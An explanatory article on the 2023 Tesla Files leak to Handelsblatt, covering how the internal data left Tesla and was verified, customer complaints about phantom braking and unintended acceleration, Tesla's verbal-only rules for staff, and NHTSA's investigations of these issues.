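# The Tesla Files: the 2023 leak to Handelsblatt of Autopilot complaints and personal data

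## How the files left Tesla and how Handelsblatt checked them

The Tesla Files are 23,398 internal Tesla files, totalling more than 100 gigabytes, that insiders passed to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt from November 2022 onwards. The main source was Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla service technician in Norway. The files contain personal data on more than 100,000 current and former employees, confidential technical documents, and thousands of complaints from customers who said their cars had braked or accelerated for no reason. Handelsblatt named the collection and began publishing its findings on 26 May 2023. The fullest account is its own series of articles, *Zu gefährlich für die Straße* ("Too dangerous for the road") by Bender, Dörner and colleagues (2023).

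Many of the complaints concern Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must keep watching the road and stay ready to take over. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a package for which Tesla charged an extra $15,000 in spring 2023. Despite its name, FSD also required a supervising driver throughout the years that the complaints cover, 2015 to 2022. Bender and colleagues point out that drivers in the United States and Europe had a legal duty to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and Tesla's manuals repeated it. In May 2021 Tesla removed the front radar sensor and relied instead on cameras, whose images an AI system interprets. In November 2022, after the last complaint in the files, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that anyone in North America could request the test version of FSD from the car's screen.

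### Krupski's route to the files

Krupski, who is from Poland, joined Tesla in November 2018 and prepared new cars for delivery to Norwegian customers. In March 2019, a Model 3 caught fire near a group of customers. He reached into the car and pulled out the burning charging component, injuring his hands. Musk thanked him by email and invited him to report other problems directly.

Krupski emailed Musk about flammable items in the service area and missing fire extinguishers, according to *Lukasz Krupski*, a case study by the whistleblower support organisation AIWI. He was also worried that technicians worked on cars standing too close together, and that the platforms for moving high-voltage batteries did not suit the weight of the cars. His manager told him that the emails had caused trouble with Musk. Within weeks, Krupski noticed monitoring software on his work laptop, and Tesla moved him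 to a less visible position and formally reprimanded him. This account rests largely on Krupski's own testimony. Tesla did not answer the New York Times when the newspaper interviewed him in 2023.

Krupski's first warnings were about safety at work. More than two years later, in late 2021, he realised how much internal information a service technician could open, according to *Lukasz Krupski*, Blueprint for Free Speech's citation for a whistleblowing prize. In a New York Times interview that appeared in the Oman Observer as *Man vs. Musk* (2023), he said he had simply typed search terms into an internal company website. The results included employees' personal details and years of customer complaints about sudden braking and acceleration.

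This time Krupski went outside Tesla, sharing the data with Aaron Greenspan, a prominent critic of the company and a short-seller who stood to gain if its share price fell. Greenspan said he began closing out his short positions shortly after hearing from Krupski. In November 2021 the two reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls in the US. Krupski said NHTSA interviewed him several times. The agency declined to comment.

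The SEC seems to have shown less interest. CNBC's *Tesla whistleblowers filed an SEC complaint in 2021* describes a complaint by an unnamed Tesla employee and an unnamed technology researcher, very probably Krupski and Greenspan. The complaint alleged, among other things, that Tesla had poor control over its internal systems. The two offered the SEC about 18,000 files, some of them public records, but the agency never contacted them, according to Singh's (2023) summary of CNBC's reporting, *Tesla Whistleblowers Allege Unheard Concerns in 2021 SEC Complaint*.

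Tesla dismissed Krupski in December 2021. WeMoral's *Whistleblower reveals 100 Gigabytes of Tesla Files*, which puts the dismissal in 2022, gives the company's stated grounds as time management and unauthorised photography. The date bears on the leak because some of the material is later than December 2021. A report on the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, dates from 25 January 2022, and the complaint tables run to March 2022. Either a later departure or another source would explain this. A second, unidentified Tesla employee did supply some of the information, according to the Oman Observer interview. Tesla at first suspected one former employee and by August 2023 accused two.

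By autumn 2022 Krupski had concluded that the regulators would not act. On 4 November he called Handelsblatt's correspondent in Tokyo, who passed him on to Sönke Iwersen, the head of the paper's investigative team. In *The Tesla Files*, their book on the investigation, Iwersen and Verfürden (2025) recall that the anonymous caller claimed to work for Tesla in Norway and warned of serious problems inside the company. Iwersen was sceptical, since most of the supposed whistleblowers he had met had agendas of their own. Air Mail reported in 2025 that within minutes of their first contact on Threema, an encrypted messaging app, Krupski sent him a spreadsheet with details of some 5,000 people Tesla had laid off. Seconds later he sent a database with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 73,000 employees. He sent more batches over the next months, including one at Christmas.

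Krupski stayed anonymous when the first articles appeared. He named himself publicly only in November 2023, in Handelsblatt and then in the international press.

### Who could open what

Most of the files appear to come from Jira, project-management software made by the Australian company Atlassian. In Jira, an employee opens a ticket for a task and assigns it to colleagues, who add comments and attach files as they work. Jira's original users were programmers, but nearly every department at Tesla had adopted it, so anyone who could read all the tickets could see work from across the company. One ticket in the files concerns a furnace in San Francisco that leaked a "pudding-like" slag, another a broken alarm at a Norwegian service centre, and a third the repair of a car whose owner said he was a friend of Musk.

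Jira has two mechanisms to prevent that. A security level applies to a single ticket and limits access to the ticket and its attachments to particular people, a department or a project team. An administrator can also assign groups and project roles to a user's profile, each of which carries certain access rights. The two mechanisms work separately, so group and role rights may still keep people out of a ticket that has no security level.

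Bender and colleagues checked the tickets' security levels and the user profiles. The great majority of tickets had no security level. The rest were marked "all", "everyone", "unrestricted" or "available to all users", even when they concerned security-critical server settings. The user profiles also suggested broad access. Joe Ward, the deputy head of Tesla's European business, apparently belonged to 73 groups, while one service employee belonged to 107 and one technician to 137. Some groups had names such as "All-Global-Admin", which sounds like an administrator's rights over the whole system. But the names are weak evidence of what members could access, and Tesla did not answer when Handelsblatt asked whether such groups gave wider access than others.

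At one point the reporters believed they had proof. Handelsblatt's business departments use Jira, and colleagues there sent Atlassian's support staff a question without mentioning Tesla. Atlassian replied that security levels are visible in a ticket's source code. The leaked tickets were archived web pages, so the reporters could check the code, and nearly all of them contained the marker "Viewable by All Users". Iwersen and Verfürden concede that, on a closer reading, the marker governed only who could read a ticket's comments. It was also the default setting. The 2023 articles classify most tickets as having no security level, which suggests that the reporters had discarded this evidence before they published.

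The better evidence comes from a Tesla employee in Las Vegas, who wrote on 20 September 2018 to the administrators of Confluence, a program that Tesla had linked to Jira. She warned that an internal review had found large amounts of confidential and sensitive data that a very large number of employees could see. Groups with names like "Employees" and "everybody" had access rights although they had more than 25,000 members. She asked her colleagues to restrict the data to people who worked with it. The files don't show whether Tesla ever reviewed Jira in the same way, but they include a January 2020 policy that put Jira tickets, depending on their subject, in one of the highest security classes.

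Two later findings support the insiders' account. According to Singh's summary, CNBC confirmed that Tesla employees had extensive access to internal applications and information. In September 2023, Handelsblatt obtained an internal notice stating that every user with a valid Tesla email address had until then received access to Jira automatically. The notice does not establish what each user could open once logged in, and Handelsblatt acknowledged that it could not establish beyond doubt the informants' claim that every employee could reach the sensitive data. Tesla did not deny that a technician might have been able to see other departments' data from around the world. Michael Verfürden, Iwersen's co-author, told Air Mail in 2025 that they still did not know whether the openness was sloppiness or a deliberate choice to let people work faster.

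### What the files contained

Handelsblatt counted 1,015 Excel spreadsheets and 213 presentations. By subject, the material it described falls roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | Salaries and home addresses of more than 100,000 current and former staff; social security numbers, apparently including Musk's; former employees' reasons for leaving; managers' feedback on individuals |
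| Customers | More than 100,000 names with private email addresses and phone numbers; some bank details |
| Driving complaints | Tables of reported braking, acceleration and crashes from 2015 to March 2022 |
| Engineering and production | Costs of individual parts; a 40-step description of how to assemble the "Roadrunner" battery module; details of the paint line at the factory in Grünheide, near Berlin |
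| Outside authorities | A Vienna prosecutor's order for the location data of a Model S, in the search for the fugitive Wirecard manager Jan Marsalek |

The Vienna prosecutor had instructed Tesla to keep that order secret from third parties. A June 2021 presentation titled "Worst things we are doing to our customers" was about brakes that squeal, grind or judder. The Cybertruck report, which Handelsblatt and the US magazine Wired published in June 2023, was a 20-page assessment of an early prototype that let in noise, steered with a delay and braked poorly.

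### The checks

At first, the reporters thought it more likely that the files were forged than that one of the world's most valuable companies had left so many secret documents open to its staff. They spent about six months investigating whether the files were authentic, using three kinds of checks, some stronger than others.

The insiders communicated only through encrypted chat until December 2022, when they agreed to meet. Handelsblatt has withheld the time and place to protect them. Over two days, insiders showed the reporters how they could search Tesla's IT system for data of every kind, open it and save it. The system never required authorisation or refused access. The demonstration is strong evidence that the files came from Tesla, because the reporters watched documents being retrieved from the system itself. It shows only what the insiders' own accounts could access, however.

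Reporters in Berlin, Düsseldorf, New York, San Francisco and Tokyo then contacted dozens of customers and employees who appear in the files. According to Bender and colleagues, all of them confirmed the entries about themselves. One former manager was reluctant to talk about Tesla until a reporter read out his employee number, exact job title and private contact details. He checked the salary listed in the files against his own papers and found it correct "to the cent". Some customers produced their correspondence with Tesla, and others showed videos of their accidents. The reporters also compared individual tickets with other files and with public sources such as social media. The employees named in those tickets did not reply.

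A few dozen people are a small sample from lists of more than 100,000, and the articles do not explain how the reporters chose them. Still, it is hard to see how a forger could have got private salary figures right for people in several countries. The customers confirmed that they had made the complaints, but this does not establish why their cars behaved as they described.

Handelsblatt asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a German research institute known for digital forensics, to examine the data. A team there examined all 23,398 files. It found no indication that the data came from anywhere other than Tesla's IT systems or their surroundings, and no traces of manipulation that would refute its authenticity. The team could not rule out a professional forgery beyond doubt, because nobody had secured the data forensically, that is, copied it at the source in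 a way that lets an examiner detect later changes. Newspaper accounts that call the files "verified" by Fraunhofer would therefore overstate the institute's opinion, which does not certify that each document is genuine.

Tesla called the files stolen. This considerably reduced the remaining doubt about their authenticity, because a company would normally be expected to say if the documents were forged.

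### Tesla's letter and the decision to publish

On 10 May 2023 Handelsblatt confronted Tesla with its findings. It asked the company 65 questions in total, including 15 about Jira and others about the safety of Autopilot. Tesla answered none of them. About a week before publication, the paper received a letter from Joseph Alm, one of Tesla's in-house lawyers. He wrote that Tesla had reason to believe a "disgruntled former employee" had abused his access as a service technician to take information out of the company, breaching his confidentiality agreement and German and EU law. He said Tesla would take legal action over the theft.

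Alm demanded that Handelsblatt send Tesla a copy of the data, delete every other copy immediately and confirm that it had done so. He argued that merely possessing such data without justification breached data-protection law, and that mishandling it could make the paper liable for violating trade secrets and dealing in stolen data. He added that using illegally obtained data in media reporting was "not allowed absent exceptional circumstances".

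After advice from its own and outside lawyers, Handelsblatt decided that the exceptional circumstances Alm had mentioned did exist, and it kept the files on that basis. Its articles gave no fuller legal argument, but they put the danger to Tesla's customers and the exposure of employees' data first. Sebastian Matthes, the editor-in-chief, gave a journalistic reason in a statement that CarExpert's *Thousands of Tesla Autopilot complaints laid bare in German report* translated: "this story belongs in the public domain."

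## What the complaint records say and how Tesla handled customers

### From a complaint to a table entry

The complaint tables probably came from Toolbox, the software Tesla's service centres use to diagnose and repair cars. According to InsideEVs, mechanics can use it to look for links between a car's error codes, or to examine a car remotely if the owner agrees. According to Bender and colleagues, Tesla staff also used Toolbox to record incidents customers reported, along with the diagnosis and any repair. An internal presentation called it the "main communication channel" between the service department and the rest of the company. The insiders said that all the leaked files were stored in Jira, so someone had presumably exported the tables from Toolbox and attached them to Jira tickets.

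Each table covers one kind of problem, which a number in the file name identifies. Handelsblatt explained four of these codes:

| Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 27973 | Customer claims that unintended acceleration occurred |
| 55538 | Automatic emergency braking for an unknown reason |
| 26977 | Customer reports a collision, accident or crash |
| 29034 | Request from an authority or legal representative, such as the police or a prosecutor |

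A service employee could use code 27973 without judging whether the car was at fault, because the code covers only what the customer claims. The wording of code 55538, at least in Handelsblatt's German version, presupposes that the car braked by itself and leaves only the reason uncertain.

For each incident, the tables give the car's model, vehicle number, mileage and installed software, a status such as "closed" or "unresolved", and notes from a technical review. These columns would allow a comparison of complaints by model or software version, but Bender and colleagues don't provide one. They also don't explain how staff chose a code, or whether one complaint could have several.

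The customers' complaints range from annoyances to collisions. One wrote that frequent phantom braking on two-lane highways made Autopilot almost unusable. Another said the car shot forward while they were dropping their son off at school. A German customer blamed Autopilot's emergency stop for a collision with the central barrier of an autobahn, and a Model S owner reported that the car drove into oncoming traffic. Other complaints concern a failure to brake. One driver nearly ran into another car at 65 km/h because Autopilot had not braked, and another hit a deer with Autopilot switched on.

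### What the counts cover

Bender and colleagues give these totals:

| Subject | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Unintended acceleration | More than 2,400 |
| Braking problems | More than 1,500, including 139 unintended emergency stops and 383 reports of phantom braking after false collision warnings |
| Crashes | More than 1,000 |
| Customers' safety concerns about driver assistance | More than 3,000 |

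The complaints date from 2015 to March 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety complaints* wrongly gives this as the period in which Tesla built the cars. Most of the incidents happened in the United States, but complaints also came from Europe and Asia, many of them from German drivers.

The four totals add up to about 7,900, but that sum probably counts many incidents more than once. A car that accelerated by itself and hit a wall could appear in the acceleration table, the crash table and, if Autopilot was on, the table of safety concerns. Handelsblatt did not say how much the tables overlap. If every crash and safety concern also appeared among the acceleration or braking complaints, the total would be closer to 3,900. Air Mail gives a similar figure, more than 4,000, for braking and acceleration together. The number of cars would be lower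 still, since some owners complained repeatedly.

Several reports can concern the same car. In March 2025, in response to a separate NHTSA investigation, Tesla found 93 reports of property damage involving only 47 cars. An updated search that November produced 49 reports on 35 cars. In another case, Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that searching its records for words likely to describe a traffic violation also brought up many unrelated items, and that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. Handelsblatt's tables avoid that problem because Tesla had already sorted them by problem code, but they depend on staff having chosen the right code.

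The acceleration and crash codes do not mention Autopilot. Only the table with more than 3,000 entries is specifically about driver assistance. Handelsblatt's editor-in-chief described it as a list of suspected Autopilot safety issues, in a note translated in CleanTechnica's *Tesla 100 GB Data Bomb Turned Over To Handelsblatt*. The 1,500 braking complaints should not all be counted as phantom braking either. Emergency stops and false collision warnings account for 522 of them, about a third, and Bender and colleagues do not describe the rest.

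After Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, acceleration complaints became rarer and phantom braking appeared, which Bender and colleagues call a new phenomenon. Their interviews do not quite fit that timing, because one customer described a sudden stop in June 2019 and another began complaining in January 2021.

### Three complaints from incident to outcome

The articles describe both the incident and the outcome of the complaint for three customers. All three were dissatisfied with Tesla and willing to talk to a newspaper, so their treatment may not have been typical.

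A doctor in California, who asked to remain anonymous, said her Tesla suddenly accelerated like a racing car while she was turning round in a car park in autumn 2021. She tried to steer but hit a cement bollard, which fell over. The car kept going until it struck a second one, and the airbag went off. Tesla blamed her, saying she had pressed the accelerator. She said the company communicated with her only orally, never by email. Tesla refused to exchange the car, which she said still sometimes accelerated by itself, and she now pays a higher insurance premium. Her entry in the files is marked "unresolved".

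Tesla's explanation amounts to pedal misapplication, which means pressing the accelerator when meaning to press the brake. The car's data could help test this explanation, but Bender and colleagues do not mention Tesla showing her any.

Manfred Schon, a software developer who used to work for the car-parts supplier Bosch, was driving to a meeting on Michigan's M-14 highway on 1 June 2019 when his Model S braked "as hard as you can imagine", he said. It had almost stopped when another car hit it from behind. He sent Tesla several emails, calling the unintended braking a safety risk and "no longer acceptable", but received no reply. He then left the car at a service centre. When he collected it several weeks later, an employee said Tesla had found no problem and could do nothing for him. Schon felt he could not sell the car to anyone else with a clear conscience, so he offered it back to Tesla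 for its market value plus the price of Autopilot, but again received no reply. His entry was also marked "unresolved".

Thomas Karl, a Swiss who had been a Tesla customer for ten years, did get written replies. He complained about a dozen false brakings in his new Model S between January and October 2021. On 5 February, an employee told him that Autopilot might handle difficult situations better in future, "if not even without errors". Another reply, on 3 May, attributed the braking "purely" to the software but added that some sudden stops were intentional, for safety. The employee wrote that the width of the lane was probably responsible in one case, but admitted that Tesla could not explain why the car had braked at that spot.

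Karl wrote again on 26 July. His car had braked hard on the A3 motorway between Flums and Sargans, just after overtaking, and he told Tesla that his nerves were giving out. In one of his emails he called the car "simply too dangerous for the road", which Handelsblatt used for its headline. Tesla's staff replied that Autopilot was behaving "absolutely normally" and asked him to look at the manual again. They repeatedly promised that updates would improve it. Karl sold the car and bought an electric Skoda. His entry was marked "closed", though he said he had never received an explanation.

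The status column therefore does not reliably show what happened. Schon's case was still open almost three years after his crash, although the service centre had sent him away. Karl's was closed without a solution. Handelsblatt did not define either label, and "closed" may mean only that staff had stopped working on the complaint.

Bender and colleagues knew of no case in which Tesla had admitted a fault in Autopilot. The email of 3 May comes fairly close to an admission, since the employee blamed the software and could not explain one of the stops. But an unexplained stop is not necessarily a defect in the legal sense, and other employees told Karl that the system was working normally.

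### The May 2018 presentation

Some Tesla engineers also considered sudden braking and acceleration dangerous. In an apparently internal presentation from May 2018, an engineer sorted problem areas into ten categories for colleagues as part of a failure analysis. Unintended braking and acceleration fell into the most serious category. According to the presentation, they impaired "the safe operation of the vehicle" and posed a direct risk to the customer's safety without warning. The trade publication electrive, in *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions*, called this particularly awkward for Tesla.

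The Tesla engineer's rating may be less remarkable than it looks, because engineers in the car industry use a similar scale in a method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a part could fail and score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection. The highest severity score in the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* is called "Hazardous-without-warning" and applies to a potential failure that affects safe vehicle operation and gives no warning. Handelsblatt did not make the connection, but the ten levels and the wording are so similar that the Tesla engineer was probably using this scale or a version of it.

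If so, the category reflects how bad the consequences could be, not how often the fault occurred. In the guide's worked example, a severity of 10, an occurrence score of 5 and a detection score of 2 give a risk number of 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. Corrective action lowers the occurrence score to 2 and the risk number to 40, but the severity stays at 10. Any manufacturer would give a very high severity score to a car braking hard by itself on a motorway, even if this happened only once in a hundred thousand cars.

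The presentation is still good evidence that at least one Tesla engineer had recognised the hazard a year before Schon's crash. A high occurrence score would make it much stronger evidence of a widespread fault, but Bender and colleagues do not report one.

### The rules for staff

The tables also contain instructions on what to tell customers. Staff who entered the technical review of an incident regularly noted that it was "for internal use only". Every entry had a note in bold type that employees could pass on the information, if at all, only "VERBALLY to the customer". They were not to copy the report into an email or text message, or leave it in a voicemail. They also needed permission to release vehicle data. If they could not prevent a lawyer from becoming involved despite this advice, they had to record the lawyer's involvement.

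Tesla kept written records, including the leaked tables, but the rules restricted customers' access to a written copy. Some English-language coverage got these rules wrong. Business Insider's *Tesla instructed employees to only communicate verbally about complaints* (2023) stated in its headline that the aim was to leave "no written record". The Los Angeles Times said the ban on written reports applied unless lawyers were involved, an exception that does not appear in the German article.

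The ban, as Handelsblatt quoted it, covers the technical report and not every message to a customer, so Karl's emails did not necessarily break it. The ban also does not explain why Schon's emails went unanswered, since an employee could have replied without copying anything from the report.

According to Air Mail, Iwersen and Verfürden argue that Tesla had a deliberate policy of giving out as little information as possible about faults. Handelsblatt did not describe a case in which Tesla found a defect internally and staff then denied it to the customer, which would have been stronger evidence for that view. Still, a customer who hears a diagnosis only in conversation has much less to show a lawyer, an insurer or a regulator.

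Critics of Tesla had made similar accusations before. In 2016 NHTSA was concerned that nondisclosure agreements might have stopped Tesla owners from reporting suspension problems, according to Fortune (2016). Tesla denied both that the suspensions were faulty and that it had used the agreements this way. In a 2019 petition asking NHTSA to investigate sudden acceleration, a man named Sparks wrote that many owners' complaints described Tesla refusing to share their cars' data after an incident, Fortune (2020) reported. The leaked rule on vehicle data fits those complaints, although it allowed staff to share data with permission.

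A more innocent explanation is that Tesla was being careful about lawsuits, as large companies often are. A service employee's first notes may be mistaken, and a claimant's lawyer could present a careless phrase as an admission. Many of the leaked files had a label claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. This suggests that staff had litigation in mind when writing many documents besides the complaint tables.

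General Motors (GM) had also trained its staff to write with lawsuits in mind. A 2008 training document listed 68 words to avoid when describing possible safety issues, including "safety" and "problem". It described "defect" as a word that "can be regarded as a legal admission", according to the Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. GM also told staff to consider how people outside the company would interpret their documents, according to CNNMoney's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014).

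GM is not a reassuring precedent, because the document came to light in an investigation into ignition switches tied to 13 deaths. GM then agreed to pay $35 million for reporting the defect too late. NHTSA (2014) criticised the training for discouraging words that engineers needed, and said that GM "desperately" had to rethink its corporate philosophy. GM's rules affected how employees described problems to one another, while Tesla's let employees write freely in the internal record but kept what they wrote from the customer.

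Tesla almost certainly wrote its rules partly to avoid legal disputes, because their wording presents a lawyer's involvement as something to prevent. The wording does not show whether Tesla was hiding defects it knew about or protecting itself against claims it thought were unfounded.

A carmaker that communicates with a customer orally must still meet its duties to the regulator. US rules require large carmakers to send NHTSA quarterly data on matters including consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, as NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* sets out. A field report is a written communication to the manufacturer, for example from its staff or a dealer, about a failure or other problem in a car it has sold. Under the definition in the Federal Register (2004), a report counts even if the manufacturer has not verified the problem or thinks the complaint has no merit.

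Toolbox entries about cars in the US would probably meet that definition, even where Tesla blamed the driver. But the definition excludes documents covered by attorney-client privilege, and Handelsblatt did not say whether Tesla claimed privilege for the complaint tables or whether any such claim was valid. Outsiders cannot easily check what Tesla reported, because NHTSA treats manufacturers' data on complaints and field reports as confidential.

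Tesla has never publicly explained the rules for staff. In January 2020, responding to Sparks's petition, it said that it investigated every claim of unintended acceleration and that, whenever it had the car's data, the car had "operated as designed". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Responds To “Sudden Unintended Acceleration” Petition To NHTSA* (2020) reproduced the statement. Every incident in the leaked tables has technical notes, which supports Tesla's claim that it investigated complaints but doesn't show how thorough the reviews were.

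Tesla defended its service more generally in December 2023, after Reuters reported that the company blamed drivers for parts it knew to be defective. Tesla's *Addressing Misleading Claims* (2024) said that the company was "truthful and transparent" with safety regulators and had hundreds of thrilled customers for every upset one. It did not mention the Tesla Files or explain why customers could not get written findings about their own cars.

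## How far the complaints are evidence of defects

### Complaints per car

Between 2015 and March 2022, the period of the complaints, Tesla delivered about 2.6 million cars with Autopilot software, according to Bender and colleagues. Dividing the leaked complaints by that number gives:

- Unintended acceleration: 2,400 ÷ 2,600,000, or about 9 complaints per 10,000 cars
- Phantom braking: 383 ÷ 2,600,000, or about 1.5 reports per 10,000 cars

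The complaint figures don't measure defect rates, and the true share of faulty cars could be much higher or much lower. Many drivers never report a sudden stop that ends harmlessly, and the leaked tables may hold only some of the reports Tesla received. But a driver who pressed the wrong pedal may sincerely report that the car accelerated by itself. The distance each car had been driven also matters, since a car delivered in 2015 had years to develop a fault and one delivered in early 2022 had only weeks. Tesla stated on its website that its cars had driven more than nine billion kilometres with Autopilot on, but Handelsblatt did not report how many of the complaints arose during that driving.

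No other carmaker's internal complaints are available for comparison. Bender and colleagues compare manufacturers by crashes with driver assistance switched on, but their figures for Tesla, Honda and Subaru add up to 373, more than the 367 they give as the total for all makers. Tesla also had more cars with advanced driver assistance on American roads than any other carmaker, so it could have the most such crashes even if its system were no worse.

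### Phantom braking

A radar sensor sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance and speed. It measures both well but locates the source of an echo only roughly, especially in height. A metal sign or bridge above the road can therefore look like a stopped car in the lane. Software that ignored all echoes from stationary objects would avoid this mistake but miss stopped cars.

A camera picks up much finer detail but does not measure distance directly, so the software has to infer from the image what an object is and how far away it is. A dark shadow across the road can resemble something solid. Jürgen Zimmermann, a Bavarian mechanic who works on up to 700 Teslas a year, told Handelsblatt that he had first suspected badly calibrated cameras. He tested this by putting weights in the boot of a car, but the results did not support it. He now thinks the software mistakes shadows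 and other harmless things for obstacles.

Even a very accurate system can brake wrongly often enough for drivers to notice. Suppose the software decides ten times a second whether to brake, and is wrong once in a million decisions. It would then brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can raise the level of certainty required for braking, but the car will then brake too late, or not at all, for some real obstacles. US law defines a safety defect as one that presents "an unreasonable risk to safety", in the words of NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021), so whether false braking counts as a safety defect depends largely on how dangerous it is.

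NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 into phantom braking in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and closed it on 29 June 2026. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints from owners and 25,731 reports from Tesla, a total of 25,900 without duplicates. It also lists 3,547 unique vehicle numbers. If that figure covers all the reports, about 51 in every 10,000 of these cars had at least one report, more than thirty times the rate calculated from the leak.

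But the two rates probably measure different things. NHTSA looked at cars that slowed down while Autopilot, FSD or adaptive cruise control was on. It excluded automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road whether or not those systems are on and gives an audible and visible collision warning when it brakes. The 383 leaked reports concern braking after false collision warnings, so many may have involved emergency braking, possibly with Autopilot off. Most reports of the phantom braking that NHTSA studied may be in other leaked tables, such as the one for safety concerns about driver assistance, or in records that never leaked.

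Owners typically told NHTSA or Tesla that their car had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Those figures range from close to the hardest braking a car can manage on dry tarmac (20 mph in one second) to a sixth of that (10 mph over three seconds). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lane. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

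With so many similar reports, it is hard to doubt that Teslas braked for no good reason. The evidence that this was dangerous is weaker. NHTSA found no collisions, but its investigation did not cover some models, including the Model S. Another driver hit Manfred Schon's Model S from behind in Michigan in 2019. Bender and colleagues also describe a pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel in November 2022, after the last leaked complaint. A Tesla changed lanes and braked abruptly, and the crash involved seven other cars and injured nine people. The driver said Autopilot was on, and NHTSA began a separate investigation.

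Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The leaked tables end in March 2022, so they cannot show this decline.

### The radar change and the training videos

Bender and colleagues inferred from the files that acceleration complaints fell and phantom braking appeared after Tesla dropped radar in May 2021. Zimmermann suggested a reason for the fall: the old radar had low resolution and could stop detecting the car ahead in a tight bend, so the Tesla would speed up as if the road were clear.

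That could happen only while the car was controlling its own speed. It would not explain why a car leapt forward in a car park with the driver in control, as the Californian doctor described. The timing is also a problem, because Tesla at first left the sensor out of new cars only. Most of the 2.6 million cars had been built with radar, and the tables end just ten months after the change. A large fall across the whole fleet would need another explanation as well, perhaps a delay in entering recent complaints. Handelsblatt published no monthly figures, so readers cannot check how large the fall was or whether it began before May 2021.

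The link with phantom braking has better support. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But complaints to the agency began to climb only in November 2021, about six months after the change. They also tended to coincide with publicity, including a 2021 recall and the opening of the investigation, which may have prompted owners to report older incidents. The change probably made phantom braking more common, but it did not cause it originally, since Schon's crash came two years earlier.

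Handelsblatt drew its other inference from a public presentation rather than the leak. At an investor event in March 2023, Tesla said it had trained its system on 14,000 videos from its fleet that showed braking because of a parked car. Bender and colleagues concluded that there had been more than 14,000 phantom brakings for stationary vehicles alone, and that Tesla knew about them.

The number of videos does not establish how often the cars braked wrongly. Some videos may show a car braking correctly, for example for a parked vehicle blocking its lane, because engineers need examples of both correct braking and false alarms to teach a system the difference. Several videos could also show the same incident. Handelsblatt was still right that Tesla knew about phantom braking on a large scale, since the company itself gave NHTSA more than 25,000 reports.

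### Unintended acceleration

Before the leak, NHTSA had examined unintended acceleration in response to a 2019 petition by Brian Sparks. He was an investor with a short position in Tesla's shares, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*. His petition and later submissions cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes. NHTSA added 14 crashes, for a total of 217, and reviewed data from cars' logs, event data recorders or cameras for 118 of them. For the other 99, data were unavailable or the agency did not obtain them.

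In January 2021 NHTSA denied the petition, concluding that pedal misapplication had caused the acceleration in every case for which it had data. In these crashes it found:

| Driver's use of the pedals | Share of crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerator pressed at least 85 per cent of the way | 97 per cent |
| Hardest press of the accelerator began within two seconds of the collision | 97 per cent |
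| No braking before impact | 90 per cent |
| Braking began less than a second before impact | 10 per cent |

These data could be misleading if an electrical fault produced a false signal from the accelerator, because the log would record a pressed pedal even if the driver's foot was elsewhere. NHTSA responded that each pedal has two sensors with independent power supplies, and that one sensor's voltage changes half as much as the other's. Suppose they read 2 volts and 1 volt. A fault that added 1 volt to both would produce 3 and 2, which breaks the expected ratio, and the system should then cut the motor's power. However, a fault that doubled both readings would preserve the ratio.

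Other evidence does not depend on the accelerator signal. The brakes are hydraulic and separate from the motor controls, so if a driver was pressing the brake, the brake data should show it. All the crashes that NHTSA considered relevant happened where a driver would expect to brake, and 86 per cent were in car parks, driveways and similar places. About half happened in the driver's first six months with the car. People who are still getting used to a car could well confuse its pedals, but there is no obvious reason why an electrical fault would affect them more than other drivers.

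According to NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), a petitioner asked the agency in 2023 to reconsider, arguing that sudden high demands on a Tesla's 12-volt electrical system might have caused some or all of the earlier incidents. The supporting paper, Belt's *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Unintended Acceleration* (2023), describes a single regulator chip that powers both the accelerator sensors and the motor's position sensor. NHTSA had rejected an earlier theory by Belt partly because Tesla's circuit information showed two separate regulators. The two descriptions may be compatible, because one chip can contain several regulators.

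The agency denied this petition on 4 December 2026, after considering further material from the petitioner, consumer complaints and information from Tesla. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found nothing to connect the petitioner's theory with the incidents drivers had reported. The agency again considered driver error the likely cause.

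Even if drivers did press the wrong pedal, the car's design might have made the mistake more likely, as Costas Lakafossis argued in another 2023 petition. In a Tesla, the electric motor slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so drivers use the brake pedal less often. Lakafossis wanted Tesla to make drivers take their foot off the pedals occasionally and use the brake before stopping completely. NHTSA rejected the petition in March 2026, reasoning in *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) that other makers' electric cars work in much the same way, that only a handful of collisions might fit the theory, and that the cars in those collisions had responded correctly to their drivers.

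The Chinese authorities were more cautious about a related risk. According to Bender and colleagues, they required a software update for about 1.1 million Teslas in 2023 because drivers might accelerate when they meant to slow down. The update covered about 97 per cent of the Teslas sold in China.

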